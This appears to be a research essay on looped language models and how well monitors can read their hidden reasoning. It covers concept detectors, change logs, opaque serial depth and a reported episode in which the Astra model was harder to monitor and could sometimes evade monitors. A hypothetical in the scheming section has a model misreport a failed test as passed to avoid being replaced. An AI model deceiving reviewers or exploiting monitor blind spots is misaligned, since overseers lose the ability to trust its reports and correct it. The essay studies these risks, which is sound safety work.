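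The team chose R for Loopie by training small models on 250 billion tokens and comparing running each layer N times with storing N times as many layers. More iterations usually helped at a fixed size, but the extra benefit was largest at two. The final recipe starts from an ordinary model with 48 layers, halves the stored layers to 24 and runs each one twice. It then uses the saved memory to speed up training, which allows a slightly larger model with 27 layers and a wider state in the same training time. This model overtook the ordinary one after about 600 billion tokens. However, the team matched the two by measured training time, and Loopie does about 42% more computation per token by the approximation above. The result therefore shows that looping can help on particular hardware, but not that it makes better use of each operation.

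Other developers have also settled on two iterations:

- *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that two passes kept about 75% of an ordinary model's training speed. Further passes added little and made training slower and less stable.
- In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), ten designs loop between 7 and 28 layers, and all of them loop twice.
- Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of a model twice and narrowed the state to keep the computation equal. It estimated that this reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute.

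Zhu and colleagues said they cut Ouro from eight iterations to four because of instability, which may be partly fixable. Prairie and colleagues traced instability to the matrix that sets how much of the old state carries over into the next iteration. Their looped model trained successfully at only one of five learning rates without limits on that matrix, and at all five with limits that keep the state from growing. Their early results also suggest that the best number of iterations rises with the training budget, so two iterations may not remain the standard.

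Compute requirements and stability therefore explain much of the move towards large blocks and few iterations, and neither depends on whether text contains steps. The diminishing returns are harder to interpret because we would also expect them if most tokens in ordinary text need little serial work, and Gao and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How the training loss shapes early iterations

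Ouro's training scores the prediction after every iteration, which seems to favour drafting an answer and improving it over working in steps. In this invented example, one version of a model drafts a prediction and improves it, and another works in steps and has no usable prediction until the end. The numbers are prediction errors for one token, in nats.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Average of all four |
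|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Working in steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.78 |

A loss that counts only iteration 4 is lower for the model that works in steps (0.1) than for the drafting model (0.4), but a loss that weights all four iterations equally is much lower for the drafting model.

Ouro's loss falls between the two because the exit gate learns the weights. For a token like this one, the gate could put nearly all the weight on iteration 4, and working in steps would again be the better strategy. The entropy term discourages this only slightly. Its coefficient β was 0.05 for most of training, so spreading the weight evenly over four iterations lowers the loss by at most 0.05 × ln 4, or about 0.07 nats. The loss therefore makes early drafts likely while the gate is still spreading its weight, but it doesn't rule out steps on tokens that need them.

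Ouro's loss also can't be the only cause of early drafts. Parcae's training computes the loss for each sequence only at its last iteration, but 90% of Parcae's tokens on MATH were already final after iteration 1, as high a share as in any Ouro model.

An experiment by Prairie and colleagues suggests why. They trained looped models with 140 million parameters in two ways. In one, they sampled a single number of iterations for each small batch of sequences. In the other, they sampled a separate number for each sequence, so every update covered more iteration counts.

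| Drawing the number of iterations | Loss after 1 iteration | Loss after 4 | Loss after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per small batch | 8.99 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Once per sequence | 3.38 | 3.01 | 2.98 |

A loss of 8.99 is equivalent to guessing among about 8,000 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.38 to guessing among about 29. The two models predict equally well after eight iterations, but only one makes usable rough predictions after the first iteration.

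The text was the same for both models, so this is good evidence that a usable early draft can come from a detail of the training recipe. The researchers did not look for steps in either model. The model with the poor early draft would be a good place to look, because its first iteration must be doing something other than producing a finished prediction, even if that is only preparation.

### Training a loop to hold written steps

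Training can also push a loop towards steps. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, developed a method called LOTUS that teaches an ordinary language model to loop and to store written reasoning in its states. It works as follows:

- The researchers insert 150 blank positions between a question and its answer, in six groups of 25. Each group corresponds to one step of a written solution.
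- The whole model runs over these positions for six iterations and updates all of them each time.
- After the last iteration, the output layer tries to read the first written step from the first group, the second step from the second group, and so on.
- The model then answers the question from the final states, without writing any of the steps.

The training loss adds the error on the answer to a small multiple of the error on the steps:

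L = L_answer + 0.05 × L_steps

Each step corresponds to a group of positions in the text, not to an iteration. All six steps develop together, and the third corresponds to the third group of positions at every iteration.

On GSM8K, the three-billion-parameter version solved 70.0% of the problems, compared with 71.5% for the same model when it wrote out its reasoning and 38.3% when it answered directly. The table shows how removing the step loss affected the steps.

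| What training scored | Problems solved | Correct step token ranked first | Correct step token in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer and the steps | 70.0% | 70.9% | 85.8% |
| The answer only | 63.3% | 9.4% | 26.5% |

The answer-only model still solved far more problems than a model that answers directly, so its loop helped. Yet applying the output layer to the loop recovered few of the written steps, even though the researchers had started from a model already fine-tuned to write such solutions. The score counts a token only at its assigned position, so the model may have represented the steps elsewhere or in another form. Still, this is the best direct evidence that a loop's iterations can improve reasoning without making the loop readable.

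The decoded steps in the full version are often real alternatives to the written ones. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses three and then four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The written solution subtracts both numbers from 16 in one step. LOTUS's states decoded to 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. But decoded steps don't always match what the model does. On a problem whose answer was 18, the last group of positions contained a valid chain ending in 18, but the model answered 30.

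Fan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions written in full sentences. It solved 68.1% of the problems, against 68.4% for written reasoning, and its reasoning phase took 141 milliseconds instead of 964. Their tests of whether the steps can be decoded cover only solutions written as equations, so it is unclear how readable the states are when the reasoning is in ordinary language.

A variant called LOTUS-aux comes closer to step alignment. During training, a second language model generates step 1 from the first group of positions after iteration 1, step 2 from the second group after iteration 2, and so on. This imposes k(t) = t directly, and the variant solved 69.9% of the problems, almost the same as LOTUS. However, the second model is as large as the main one, so it can work out much of each step itself. When the researchers applied only its output layer to the states after the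 last iteration, the correct step token ranked first just 12.4% of the time, so the schedule exists but detecting it takes a powerful readout.

LOTUS also suggests a limit on how many steps fit inside one iteration. Each of its iterations runs an entire language model, yet the trained model solved only 22.7% of problems when stopped after one iteration, compared with 55.0% after three and 70.0% after six. Stopping early puts this model at a disadvantage because it had learned to use six iterations, but a separate model trained to use only four still solved just 52.6%. School-level maths problems apparently need more serial work than one pass of a model this size provides.

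So developers can train a loop to work in steps with little loss of accuracy. But LOTUS learned its steps by being trained to reproduce written solutions, and ordinary pretraining has no such target. Huginn and Ouro are closer to the answer-only model, whose steps were mostly unreadable.

### Looped models and models that grow

In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison on ordinary text. They trained looped models, ordinary models of the same depth and depth-grown models on the same general text. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers, and the developers add more by copying the middle ones. The copies have their own weights, so they can learn to do different things, and the model never loops.

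Looped models turned out to resemble depth-grown ones more than ordinary ones. The comparison used models with 24 layer applications, based on a design with 1.7 billion parameters:

- In the ordinary model, the late layers changed the prediction relatively little. In the looped and grown models, they kept changing it.
- On short problems that require tracing the value of a variable, the ordinary model's accuracy levelled off earlier than that of the others.
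- In the looped and grown models, the size of attention's contribution to the state rose and fell in a cycle of four layers, the size of the repeated or copied block.

The grown model shows a cycle even though nothing forces its layers to stay alike. This suggests that training on ordinary text doesn't remove the repetition from a model that began with repeated layers. The larger Ouro's 48 layers began as copies of 24, so some computation may already repeat within a single iteration, where a reading taken between iterations would miss it.

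Kapl and colleagues conclude that looping and growing share a form of iterative computation. There is good evidence that both repeat something every four layers, but each cycle could be a step that moves one link along a chain or a refinement that rereads the context and improves the same draft. The study's tests don't track intermediate results, so they can't distinguish between the two.

The study also varied the block size while keeping the total depth fixed. The scores are averages over simple reasoning tasks, such as copying words and tracing variables.

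| Model | Block and iterations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Based on 360 million parameters | 4 layers × 8 | 17.0% |
| | 8 layers × 4 | 20.0% |
| | 16 layers × 2 | 31.3% |
| | 32 separate layers | 30.0% |
| Based on 1.7 billion parameters | 4 layers × 6 | 33.8% |
| | 12 layers × 2 | 41.2% |
| | 24 separate layers | 34.6% |

Larger blocks did better here, but Saunshi and colleagues found that four layers with six iterations beat 12 layers with two on their reasoning chains. The tasks and training text differ, and a larger block also has more parameters, so neither result isolates the effect of block size. Together they are not clear evidence that small blocks make text-trained models better at working through chains.

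These models would allow a more direct test. The smallest has the same four layers and eight iterations as the main node puzzle model of Sesodia and colleagues, but it was trained on about 200 billion tokens of text. Checking whether its intermediate results appear in order across iterations would keep the shape of the loop fixed while the training changed. That model may be too weak to be informative, since looping raised its score only from 14.0% to 17.0%. The larger model with four layers and six iterations is a better candidate, because looping doubled its score from 16.6% to 33.8%. If its intermediate results appeared in order on variable-tracing problems, the size of Ouro's block would become a much more likely reason for the missing steps in Ouro. If they didn't, the text and the training signal would be the more likely causes.

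## What this means for reading hidden reasoning and scheming

If looped language models worked in steps, a monitor (a person or program that looks for misbehaviour) could read their unwritten reasoning as a transcript. The results from Huginn and Ouro give little reason to expect one. But a monitor could still learn something from a loop without knowing which step each iteration performs. There are at least three ways to try:

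- An ordered transcript turns the state after each iteration into a step of the model's reasoning. It needs step alignment.
- A concept detector looks for one idea, such as deception, in every iteration. The idea has to be readable somewhere in the loop, but the order doesn't matter.
- A change log lists the words for which the leading prediction changed between iterations. It needs only an output layer that can turn each iteration's state into a word.

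### A hypothetical scheme

Suppose a company asks a looped model to test some software and report the results. One test fails, and the model writes "All tests passed." In this invented example, the false report comes from a scheme with three parts:

- a goal that the developers did not intend, which is to stay in use instead of being replaced
- awareness of oversight, since a reviewer will read the report
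- a plan, which is to leave out the failed test

None of this appears in the text. The table shows what each way of reading could reveal.

| | Goal | Awareness of oversight | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered transcript | yes, if the model works it out as a step | yes, on the same condition | yes, with its link to the goal |
| Concept detector | only if someone built a detector for this goal | probably, if someone built a detector for "a person will check this" | a detector for deception might fire, but it wouldn't reveal the plan |
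| Change log | no | no | perhaps, if "passed" replaced "failed" |

The transcript would be the most useful, because only a transcript shows how the goal, the awareness of oversight and the plan connect. But even a loop that worked in perfect steps might not provide it. A goal can be a standing preference that the weights add to the state on every prompt. It would then be present in every iteration and never appear as the result of a step. The same is true of awareness of oversight if the prompt mentions the reviewer, so the plan is the only part that clearly has to be worked out.

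Training a probe also requires labels, and nobody has a collection of real schemes with the correct steps marked. The output layer needs no labels, but it gives only single words, which can be ambiguous. For example, "reviewer" could appear simply because the model is writing a report for a reviewer. Developers can train a loop to hold readable steps, as LOTUS showed for maths, but a scheming model might not use the steps it learned to display.

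If the step structure seen on puzzles carries over to text-trained loops, the transcript, the detector and the log could all work. If ordinary text gives the iterations no single algorithm to follow, the transcript fails, but the detector and the log lose little because neither depends on a schedule. If looping mainly refines a draft, the early iterations hold earlier versions of the answer, so the log would record discarded versions and a detector would have to find the goal alongside them.

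### Detecting a concept at any iteration

Write d(h) for a detector's score on a state, such as a probe's estimate that the model is deceiving someone. The monitor raises an alarm on a token if

max over t of d(h(t)) > c

where c is a threshold. Shuffling the iterations would leave the maximum unchanged, which is why the rule needs no schedule. However, more iterations give the detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose it fires wrongly on 0.1% of states, and its errors are independent. It would then raise a false alarm on 0.4% of tokens in Ouro, with four iterations, and on about 3% in Huginn, with 32. Successive states resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

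There appears to be no published test of scheming in a looped language model. The nearest studies use models that reason in continuous thoughts.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) examined such models after the researchers had given them a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The unsafe reasoning took place entirely in the continuous thoughts, and probes on those thoughts detected it even when the output looked harmless. The probes also transferred well to new conditions, which the researchers take as evidence that they detected the "armed" state and didn't simply predict the output. These probes are the closest thing to a scheming detector for hidden reasoning. But the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew which examples to label as unsafe, and a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops on its own.

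Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much less a monitor can detect when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. They compared versions of one language model, with about a billion parameters, that answer directly, write out their reasoning, or use continuous thoughts. The monitor had to detect when a model relied on a hint. Each model answered every question twice, once with an added sentence that suggested the correct answer. The researchers counted an answer as hint-reliant if the hint changed it to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

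Their most reliable monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activations at the answer. The table gives its approximate scores on the kind of question it was trained on and on a new set. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random hint-reliant answer above a random answer that isn't hint-reliant, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each thought back into a written step.

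| How the model reasons | Maths | Maths, new set | Everyday questions | Everyday questions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Continuous thoughts (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Continuous thoughts (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On maths, whether the reasoning was written or hidden made little difference. On everyday questions, the accuracy of the probe for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance on the new set, even though SIM-CoT ties every thought to a written step.

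Monitors that read text did well only when the hint left a visible contradiction. In the maths problems, 79% of hint-reliant answers contradicted the last step the model wrote, compared with 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. Forcing a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from a random other question raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82. Decoding the continuous thoughts with the logit lens closed the gap with written reasoning on maths, but on everyday questions it gave mostly unreadable fragments.

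Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their evidence for this is stronger for hints than for scheming. They fine-tuned the models to rely on hints, and could label every example by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. Nobody can remove a hidden goal in the same way. They also list looped models among the designs they did not test.

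A detector also has to look at states that affect the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing the continuous thoughts of a Coconut model hardly changed its answers, whereas disturbing written reasoning changed them a lot. Probes on those thoughts could therefore be monitoring states that have little effect on the answer. This is less of a worry for looped models because every answer must pass through the loop, but a detector could still pick up information in the state that the model doesn't use. Asking the model what it is thinking about is unlikely to be a good substitute for a detector, since Huginn couldn't name the unrelated concepts that researchers had added to its state.

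### A log of changed words

A change log is the easiest of the three to build. In the six models whose predictions settle early, it would flag only a minority of words, and a reviewer could read those first. In Huginn, it would flag about two-thirds of words, so a useful log would have to ignore changes in the first eight or so iterations.

In the hypothetical report, the log might show "failed" as the top prediction after iteration 1 and "passed" after iteration 3. That entry deserves a closer look, but the loop may only have corrected a poor first guess, and the log alone isn't enough to tell that apart from deception. The log would also contain many harmless entries, such as "so" becoming "therefore".

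The log can miss a scheme completely. If Ouro settles on "passed" within its first iteration, the leading word doesn't change afterwards and the log records nothing. Most of the change in the predicted probabilities also comes after the leading word is final, so the log misses that too. Logging large shifts in probability as well would catch some of this, but it would add entries.

Discarded predictions contain information. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3% to 11% of the words in a prompt, an earlier iteration predicted the correct next word but the last one did not. But taking a majority vote across iterations never did better than the best single iteration, so this simple rule did not pick out the useful predictions.

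### How much a model can work out between words

How much these methods matter depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (*The Depth Ceiling*, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which several branches of equal length lead away from a start node. The prompt lists the arrows and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must answer immediately with the first node on that branch. If the branches are S→A→B→C and S→D→E→F and the target is C, the model has to trace C back to B and then to A, because nothing near the start distinguishes A from D.

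Training rewarded only the final answer, and each model trained on branches of a single length. A small transformer with eight layers learned to plan over three steps, and adding layers didn't increase that number. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, reached seven steps with its written reasoning turned off. The test was lenient, since a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

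The models seem to have more trouble learning the method than carrying it out. Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could then solve problems of up to eight. Earlier work that mixed short and long problems in training had reached at least 15 steps. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the path, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

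The result gives some support to chain-of-thought monitoring, because it suggests that models need to write down long plans.

This result may not carry over to looped models. The study included no model known to be looped, and weight sharing may make this kind of repeated step easier to learn. Ordinary text also mixes short chains with long ones, so it is closer to the mixed training that reached 15 steps.

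The scheme in the software report needs only two or three steps. The model reasons that a reviewer will read the report and that a failed test could lead to replacement, so it leaves the failed test out. Ordinary models can already plan that far without writing out their reasoning. A ceiling of seven or eight steps is therefore reassuring only about schemes that need longer plans.

Hidden serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations between readable points. It limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and this limit isn't tied to a particular puzzle. Its value depends on which points count as readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* provides a program that calculates an upper bound on this depth for any neural network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a standard for deciding which points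 count. Under that standard, written tokens can still count after the usual forms of later training, including reinforcement learning.

If we counted the state after each iteration as readable, as well as the written tokens, the hidden depth would fall from 96 layers to 24 in the smaller Ouro, from 192 to 48 in the larger one, and from 132 to 6 in Huginn. These differences are so large that the choice of whether to count those states as readable needs evidence.

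*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows what such evidence could look like. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes. It carries both the draft words and a set of vectors from one pass to the next. Its hidden depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4, if those vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

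To find out which figure applies, the researchers reduced the vector at each position to its few most likely words. Performance on their benchmarks held up when they kept only the top eight words, or only the words with a probability above 3%. The words above 3% were mostly guesses at the final text at that position or nearby, so the model wasn't relying on much that an observer couldn't read.

The same test on Ouro would replace the state after each iteration with the few words it predicts as most likely, then check whether Ouro's answers stay the same. Ouro could easily fail because it passes on the full state, which also has to carry information about the prompt, whereas DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from its word predictions. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's design and training.

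They also separate two kinds of transparency: understanding a model's intermediate states, and using those states to reconstruct how it reached its output. DiffusionGemma did well on the first, but reconstruction remained hard because any word can change in any pass, and later words can influence earlier ones. Similarly, a looped model's states could be clear enough for a detector or a log without providing a transcript of its reasoning.

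### Looping and the written chain of thought

Looping could also weaken monitoring indirectly, if a model that does more work inside the loop writes less of it down. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this with hints in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. Their score divides how often a monitor notices the hint's influence by how often, at minimum, the hint must have mattered. If a model gets 80% of questions right with a hint and 40% without, at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. If the monitor flags 40% of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The score can't exceed 1.

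The looped model Nanbeige averaged 81%, compared with 67% to 77% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models differ in training data and much else, so this is only weak evidence that looping is harmless.

The team could isolate the loop's effect in Ouro by changing the number of iterations. When they told the model to conceal the hint's influence, going from four to eight iterations lowered the score on three of eight tasks, by up to 36 points, and made little consistent difference on the others. Changes in accuracy or in the length of the written reasoning didn't explain the drops. But Ouro was trained with four iterations, so some of the effect may come from running it for more.

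### The GPT-6 Astra episode

These questions reached the news on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

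Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

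Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

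| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Astra uses looping | Reported from an anonymous source. Pachocki didn't deny it, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use. |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki, without layer or iteration counts. |
| Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Confirmed by OpenAI. |
| Looping caused the fall | Disputed. OpenAI credits other causes. |

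Researchers outside OpenAI still treated the architecture as uncertain after the release. Wang and colleagues called it speculation in October, and Raschka referred to rumours.

OpenAI traced most of the fall to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and were sometimes empty. When it compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed, though not on every test. On one set of health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

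Astra can also do more without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Korbak and argues that the fall is too large for that explanation. It estimates that Astra's general ability alone would have put the maths figure at 5 to 9 minutes. It counts looping among several possible causes, but accepts that Astra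 uses only a small amount of it.

The system card doesn't rule out that looping played a part, because its statement about architecture covers only the model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that this control rose together with the ability to work without writing out reasoning, which extra depth should improve. But this is only a possibility, and outsiders can't test it without a version of Astra that differs only in its loop.

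### Depth, readability and the number of iterations

Two models of equal depth might differ in how much hidden planning they actually do, because depth measures how much serial work a model could do, not how easily it learns to do it. In the node puzzle, looped models learned under training settings where equally deep stacks failed, and Xu and colleagues found that learning the method was the main obstacle to longer plans. This weakens one defence of looping, which is that only depth matters. On that view, a monitor should worry equally about a 32-layer block that runs twice and a stack of 64 separate layers, because both allow equally long chains of dependent operations. Pachocki's statement relies on this reasoning, and the Nanbeige comparison is consistent with it.

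Looping may also help monitors. If training requires a usable prediction after every iteration, as Ouro's does, the output layer can read the state each time. This helps the log, and probably detectors, though less in a model that loops only twice. Even when the output layer can read a next word from a state, the state can contain much that the layer doesn't show. It is unknown whether Astra has this advantage, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the loop.

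Critics of Astra mostly worry about the models that may follow it. Several experts told Kahn that Astra's own reasoning might not be much harder to monitor, but that OpenAI's example could lead other companies to adopt looping and extend it until a model's reasoning becomes completely opaque. A developer can increase the number of iterations without adding parameters. Wang and colleagues did this with Ouro, doubling the larger model's effective depth from 192 to 384 layers.

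So far, adding iterations has brought little benefit. In tests, the larger Ouro model's average accuracy was about 76% with four iterations and 77% with eight, and most of the recent designs loop only twice. Developers therefore have less reason to add iterations to current models, but they could train a model to make good use of them. Limiting iterations alone wouldn't prevent this loss of monitorability, because a developer could add ordinary layers instead. A limit on hidden serial depth would cover both iterations and layers.
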